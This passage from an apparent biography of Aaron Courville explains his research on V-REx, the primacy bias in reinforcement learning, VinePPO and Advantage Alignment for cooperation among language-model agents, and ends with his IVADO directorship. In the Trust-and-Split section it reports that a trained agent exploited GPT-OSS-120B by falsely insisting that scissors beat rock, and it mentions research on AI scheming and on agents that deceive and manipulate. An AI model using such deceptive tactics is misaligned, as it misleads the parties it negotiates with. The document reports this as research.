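θ stands for the network's parameters, Rₑ is its error (or "risk") in environment *e*, and *m* is the number of environments. The weight β sets how strongly the method penalizes differences in error between environments. When β = 0, the method reduces to ordinary training.

Suppose β is 1 and there are two environments. A predictor with errors of 0.1 and 0.5 has a total error of 0.6 and a variance of 0.04, so it scores 0.64. Another, with errors of 0.3 and 0.32, has a total error of 0.62 and a variance of 0.0001, so it scores 0.6201. Lower scores are better, so the method selects the second predictor despite its higher total error.

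The reason for this choice is that a large difference in error between training environments may grow at test time. The first predictor's error rises by 0.4 from one environment to the other. If the data changed again by the same amount in the same direction, its error would reach 0.9, while the second predictor's would be 0.34. Krueger and colleagues also proposed a version that directly minimizes the worst such extrapolated error, but found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective.

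They also showed that comparing a predictor's errors across environments can help identify the causes of the variable it predicts. In a linear model, a predictor that relies on the wrong variables can have equal errors across interventions on a variable only if those interventions satisfy a quadratic equation. This equation has at most two solutions, so three different interventions on each variable rule out the wrong predictors. The proof assumes that all the causes are observed and that the environments differ only through interventions on the inputs.

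Their best-known experiment used Colored MNIST, in which a network has to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The digits are red or green, and color predicts the answer 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. Noise in the labels limits a predictor that uses only shape to 75% accuracy in all three environments.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
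|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Ordinary training without color | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The penalty's weight, β, has to be large to produce this result. If risk is measured as the share of mistakes, the color predictor has errors of 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training environments, while the shape predictor has an error of 0.25 in both. The shape predictor scores better only if β is above 80. IRM is an earlier method with a similar aim.

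V-REx did better than IRM when the mix of digits or colors also changed between environments, and better than both IRM and ordinary training on two simulated robotics tasks with misleading inputs. It did poorly when some environments were noisier than others. V-REx cannot distinguish errors that more learning would remove from unavoidable ones, so it may make predictions worse in the clean environments to match the error level in the noisy ones.

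Ishaan Gulrajani, who had worked with Courville on GANs and was by then at Facebook, and David Lopez-Paz made a broader criticism in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They argued that papers in this field were hard to compare because researchers chose training settings in different ways, sometimes using the test data. Using their benchmark, DomainBed, they trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training with eight specialized methods on seven image datasets. With a large modern network and careful tuning, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, and the best specialized method averaged 67.2%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average under any of their three ways of choosing settings.

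V-REx was not among the methods they tested, but the criticism applies to it too, because its main Colored MNIST results used settings tuned on the test set. Krueger and colleagues noted this in their table and agreed that the tuning was inappropriate. They then ran V-REx on the four DomainBed datasets that needed the least computation, choosing the settings without the test data.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | V-REx |
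|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 77.9% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 66.7% |

The averages are almost identical, at 70.7% and 70.6%. V-REx's large advantage on Colored MNIST disappeared, although the figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because DomainBed uses each of the three environments in turn as the test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not rule out that specialized methods can help. Each method relies on an assumption about what stays the same between environments, and nobody can check that assumption in advance. The evidence for V-REx is therefore strongest on problems designed to contain the kind of change it addresses. Researchers have since tried it elsewhere, including in *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022).

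### The primacy bias in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent's data change as it learns, because its actions determine what it sees next. Many agents store their experience in a replay buffer and train repeatedly on random samples from it. This reduces the amount of new data they need but favors early experience. If an agent draws one sample per step from everything it has seen, the expected number of times it draws the *i*-th experience by step *T* is about ln(T/i). After a million steps, it will have drawn the 100th experience about nine times on average, but the 500,000th less than once.

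Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents can overfit to early experience so badly that they fail to learn from what comes later. They named the effect after the human tendency to give too much weight to first impressions. All five authors were at Mila, and Courville was again listed last.

In an extreme first test, the researchers had a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points and update its networks on them 100,000 times before normal training resumed. Almost a million steps later, it had still not recovered. In a second experiment, an agent that updated its networks nine times per step performed poorly. A new agent with random weights learned quickly when given the first agent's replay buffer, so the first agent had collected good enough data but could no longer learn from them.

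To fix this, they reset some or all of the layers in the agent's networks to random values at regular intervals and kept the replay buffer. For Atari games they reset only the last of five layers, probably because the earlier layers had learned useful features of the images. For robots with simple numerical inputs they reset the whole network.

| Algorithm and test | Without resets | With resets |
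|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots, numerical inputs | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots, camera images | 569 | 762 |

The scores are averages over the middle half of the results, which limits the influence of unusually good or bad runs. On the Atari scale, 0 is random play and 1 is a human score. The improvements range from 26% to 34%, although the confidence intervals for SAC overlap. Resets helped most when agents trained heavily on each piece of data, and more than doubled SAC's score at 32 updates per step. They did not help much on tasks the agent already learned reliably.

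Standard ways of reducing overfitting, such as penalizing large weights, did not solve the problem. Emptying the buffer at each reset made performance much worse, which suggests that resets work because the agent can relearn from everything it has collected. Performance drops briefly after each reset, which could matter for an agent in real use, and researchers have to choose the interval between resets by hand. Nikishin and colleagues offered no theory of when resets should work.

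Courville and several co-authors used resets again in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023). According to the paper, its Atari agent beat the human score on 12 of 26 games after about two hours of play on each.

Later researchers saw the primacy bias as part of a wider problem called plasticity loss, in which networks gradually become less able to learn. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several mechanisms, including units that stop responding and weights that grow too large. The underlying cause is still unknown, according to *AltNet* (2025). Resets may not be enough, since *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) found that agents with resets still favored early experience, and that frequent resets could make this worse. Its method also makes the agent sample old experience less often.

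Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) later applied the idea to language models in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, using "primacy bias" to mean a model's reliance on what it learned before reinforcement learning began. Training on a mixture of easy and hard problems mainly improved performance on the easy ones. Training on hard problems did more to extend what the models could solve, but if it went on too long, they began to forget the easy ones.

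## Language models, cooperation between agents and IVADO, 2024 to 2026

By then, Courville's group had also tried resets on language models. *Aaron C. Courville* lists *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* among his 2023 papers, and several later titles concern training language models by RL. A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When researchers train it by RL, the reward is a score for the text it writes.

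### Credit for reasoning steps

A solution to a math problem may take many steps, but the score usually comes only at the end, so the algorithm has to work out which steps deserve credit. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard RL algorithm, trains a second network to predict how likely an unfinished solution is to succeed. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) instead measures this by having the model write several continuations from an intermediate step and checking how many reach the right answer. For instance, if 3 out of 10 continuations starting before a step succeed and 8 out of 10 starting after it do, the step gets a credit of 0.5. According to the abstract on Mila's website, VinePPO consistently did better than PPO, was more efficient and changed the original model less. Courville was the sixth of the paper's seven authors.

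Long reasoning also takes a lot of computation. A standard model uses all the earlier tokens to produce each new one, so doubling the length of the reasoning roughly quadruples the computation. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), which Courville co-wrote, proposes training a model to reason from a state of constant size. The computation then grows only in proportion to the length, but the model has to fit everything it will need later into that state.

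### Three social dilemmas

VinePPO and *The Markovian Thinker* deal with one model working alone, but Courville has also studied agents that learn while interacting with each other, at least since a 2019 paper on the board game Diplomacy. Much of this work concerns social dilemmas, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. In a recent example of such a dilemma, so many programs were collecting language-model training data from small code-hosting sites at once that some of the sites went down.

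Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested how RL affects language models in such situations. The paper appeared in November 2025 and has since been revised. Dereck Piche and Mohammed Muqeeth are joint first authors, and Courville is the last of the six authors.

The researchers used three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds. The first is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player always scores more in a single round by defecting, whatever the other does, but two players who always defect get a third of the points they would get by always cooperating. Language models' training data probably includes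 descriptions of this game, so the researchers left out its name and called the two moves A and B.

In the second game, Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both players know all the values. Each player then proposes how many of each type to take. If the two proposals for a type total more than the number available, the game divides those items in proportion to the proposals.

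Trust-and-Split, a game the researchers designed for the paper, adds private information and conversation. Two players divide ten coins. Each has a secret rock, paper or scissors hand, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, which can be a lie, before both propose a split. Both players see the hands and proposals at the end of the round, so a player can respond to a lie in the next one.

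If both players ask for all ten coins, each gets five. Five coins are worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand asks for nothing, the other gets 100 and the average is 50. The players expect to win equally often, so over many rounds both do better by asking for nothing when they have the losing hand.

### Ordinary training makes models greedy

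The researchers first trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO, a common RL method that compares each attempt with the average of similar attempts. Each model played against a copy of itself, and each copy learned from its own rewards. All of the models ended up with the payoffs of greedy play in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, training removed the models' initial tendency to cooperate. In Split No-Comm, they learned to ask for as much as possible of every item, including those they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

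Earlier work had found the same with small networks that began with no knowledge. Language models had already learned human norms from text and the training that followed, which might have made them behave differently, but in these games the norms did not last through RL. The models were small, however, with at most about eight billion parameters.

One remedy is to reward each agent for the sum of both agents' payoffs. Piche and colleagues tried this in Trust-and-Split, and the agents averaged 49.9 points per round with each other, almost the maximum. Against a greedy agent, however, they averaged 17.5 while their opponent took 50.6. To avoid this, an agent has to stop cooperating with opponents that exploit it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the classic strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

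### Advantage Alignment

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, an algorithm that accounts for how the other player will learn from the agent's actions. Researchers now call this approach opponent shaping. LOLA learned tit-for-tat, but its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

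Courville and his collaborators developed several alternatives. In *Best Response Shaping*, the agent trains against a "detective", a network that approximates the best possible response to the agent's strategy. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a much simpler method that changes only one quantity in ordinary RL, the advantage. This is how much better an action turns out than the agent's average result in the same situation. Ordinary RL makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage in round *t* with

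Cₜ = Aₜ + βγ Bₜ Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aₖ

Aₜ is the agent's own advantage and Bₜ is the other agent's. The sum covers all rounds *k* before *t*. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and gives recent rounds more weight. β sets the strength of the added term, and with β = 0 the method reduces to ordinary RL.

Suppose β and γ are both 1, and an action has an advantage of 0.5 for the agent taking it and −1 for the other agent. Ordinary RL would encourage this action. If the agent's past advantages add up to +2, the new value is 0.5 + (−1 × 2) = −1.5, so training discourages the harmful action. If they add up to −2, the value is 0.5 + (−1 × −2) = 2.5, so training encourages the same action as retaliation.

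The formula is derived from the assumption that the other agent is more likely to choose an action the more reward it expects to follow. If an agent helps the other after doing well and harms it after doing badly, the other's future reward depends on how the agent fares, so the other has a reason to treat it well. However, the sum measures only how well the agent has done, not why. An agent that did well through exploitation would get the same push toward helping its opponent as an agent whose opponent was generous.

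*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* also proves that the method preserves Nash equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Constant defection by both players is a Nash equilibrium of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, so training can still end in this greedy outcome.

### Adapting the method to language models

Piche and colleagues had to make two main changes. The first was in how they estimated advantages. Sampling fresh continuations from every point, as in VinePPO, would take too much computation in a conversation with many turns. They instead played several complete games with the same random events, such as the same sequence of hands, and compared each game's later rewards with the average of the others. Differences between the games then come from the players' actions rather than luck.

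They also kept a buffer of earlier versions of the agent. On average, the agent played half of its games against one of these instead of its current self. Without the buffer, an agent may learn to do well only against its latest version.

Both changes raised rewards, though not in every game. Removing the buffer cut the average reward in Split No-Comm from 111 to 83, about what greedy agents get. Removing the grouping of games cut the reward in Trust-and-Split from 41 to 27. When the researchers kept both but set β to zero, every run became greedy, so the added term produces the cooperation. These comparisons used three runs per setting.

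For each game, the researchers tried strengths (β) of 0.5, 1 and 2 for the added term and used the lowest that reliably prevented greedy play, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in Trust-and-Split. If β is too large, agents can increase the term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

### Payoffs and robustness

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 2.96 points per round when playing each other, out of a possible 3. Against an opponent that always defects, they lost the first round and then defected too. The table gives average points per round in the other two games, over eight training runs. In Split No-Comm, the greedy and cooperative opponents follow fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, they are models that the researchers trained with ordinary RL, the greedy one on its own payoffs and the cooperative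 one on the sum of both players' payoffs.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperative against greedy | 68.3 against 141.7 | 17.5 against 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment against greedy | 82.0 against 86.5 | 26.2 against 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment against cooperative | 134 against 102.7 | 44.9 against 37.1 |

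Agents trained with Advantage Alignment scored much higher when paired with each other than greedy agents did, and they lost very little when paired with greedy agents. The 109.8 points in Split No-Comm are about 86% of the maximum. Two of the eight runs in each game ended in greedy play, which lowered the averages. The other six averaged about 46 in Trust-and-Split. In both games, the agents took more than an equal share from unconditional cooperators. This is consistent with the method's aim, since an agent has less reason to hold back against an opponent that never retaliates.

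Simply telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

The researchers then tested whether a new agent could learn to exploit a fixed opponent in Trust-and-Split. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, the new agent began to gain an advantage after about 50 training steps. It sometimes insisted that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. The new agent learned to exploit GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, after about 150 steps, although the researchers could afford only one run. In eight runs against a fixed agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the new agent found no way to gain an advantage and learned to cooperate.

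This comparison favors Advantage Alignment, because its agent had trained on the game and the two OpenAI models had not. It also does not show how those models would have done with more time to reason. The result for Advantage Alignment is more informative than the comparison, because the new agent was free to learn any strategy and still ended up cooperating. But Piche and colleagues do not rule out that a different opponent could do better.

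### Limits of the experiments

All three games have only two players. The formula extends to more, and *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that adds up the advantages of all the other agents. Courville was the last author of that paper too. No experiment has yet shown that the extended version works for language models in larger groups.

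Training also requires the other agent's rewards, because the formula includes that agent's advantage. This is easy when a developer trains a model against copies of itself. It would be much harder for companies whose agents deal with each other in a market, because they would have to share what their agents are trying to achieve. After training, the agent no longer needs this information and acts only on what it can observe.

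All the successful results come from the Qwen 2.5 family. When the researchers trained Olmo 3 7B with the same settings, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and the output became malformed. They had not tuned the settings for Olmo, so the failure may be fixable. The Qwen models were also sensitive to the required answer format.

### Scientific Director of IVADO

Courville had been a scientific adviser to IVADO since 2022. In March 2025 he became its interim Scientific Director when Yoshua Bengio stepped down to spend more time on AI safety research and international AI policy. IVADO announced a competition for the permanent post in *Yoshua Bengio to Take Over as Special Advisor and Founding Scientific Director* (2025). A committee of IVADO's chief executive and representatives from the five partner universities and three member organizations was to recommend a candidate to the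 board. On 30 April 2025, IVADO announced Courville's appointment as its second Scientific Director.

The Scientific Director's job is to set IVADO's research strategy, strengthen its ties with universities and companies, and encourage projects that cross disciplines. Much of this work concerns R3AI, the research and innovation program that IVADO developed under Bengio. Courville gave opening remarks at the consortium's 2025 Digital Futures event, according to the event program (IVADO, 2025). He appears to still hold the post, since Mila's profile lists him as Scientific Director and IVADO's gives no end date.

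IVADO also runs a research group on AI safety and alignment, known as R10, which Bengio was co-leading in March 2025. IVADO's *Accelerating Safe AI* describes its three areas of research: unsafe behavior and bias in language models, ways of explaining what the models do, and safe behavior when several agents interact. Courville is one of its researchers, and four of its twelve projects list him:

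| Project | Other researchers listed |
|---|---|
| Evaluating LLM biases | Gauthier Gidel |
| Vulnerabilities in web agents | Gauthier Gidel, Chris Pal, Siva Reddy |
| Robust autonomous agents | Chris Pal |
| Robust multi-agent learning | Audrey Durand, Dhanya Sridhar |

The last project is the closest to Courville's work on social dilemmas. His former co-author David Krueger is the only researcher listed for a project on AI "scheming". Courville is not listed on the group's projects on explaining models.

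The group's description goes further than anything Courville has said himself. In it, the group warns that companies release language models much faster than researchers can study their safety, mentions a growing risk of catastrophic harm, and suggests that future agents may deceive and manipulate people. The group also expects to advise the government on AI safety. The description is unsigned and covers more than a dozen researchers, so it does not establish what Courville himself thinks about these risks.

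IVADO (2025) announced a semester on autonomous agents, including a workshop on their capabilities and safety, while Courville was interim director. The scientific committee it named included Bengio but not Courville.

### Public statements on safety and governance

In IVADO's announcement of his appointment, Courville said his priority was close ties with the academic community and called for "strong leadership on issues of ethics and interdisciplinarity". He did not specify which ethical issues he meant or what IVADO should do about them.

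In May 2019 he was one of 24 participants in a CIFAR roundtable on AI ethics, along with Bengio, Timnit Gebru and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI. The published summary lists concerns about military uses, surveillance and deepfakes, which people make with generative models of the kind Courville helped develop. It also advises against wild speculation about AI's effects, good or bad. It does not attribute these points to individual participants.

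Courville has also discussed AI on STEMcast, a student-oriented science podcast. The notes for the episode, *Deep Learning with Prof. Aaron Courville*, mention game theory and explainable AI but don't give his views on risk. In the paper on social dilemmas, he and his five co-authors acknowledged that their experiments showed a way to out-negotiate advanced models. They argued that exposing the problem would do more good than harm in the long term.

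Courville's colleagues Bengio, Goodfellow and Krueger signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. It is unconfirmed whether Courville signed it, and he has made no known public statement of his own on catastrophic risk or on how governments should regulate AI.
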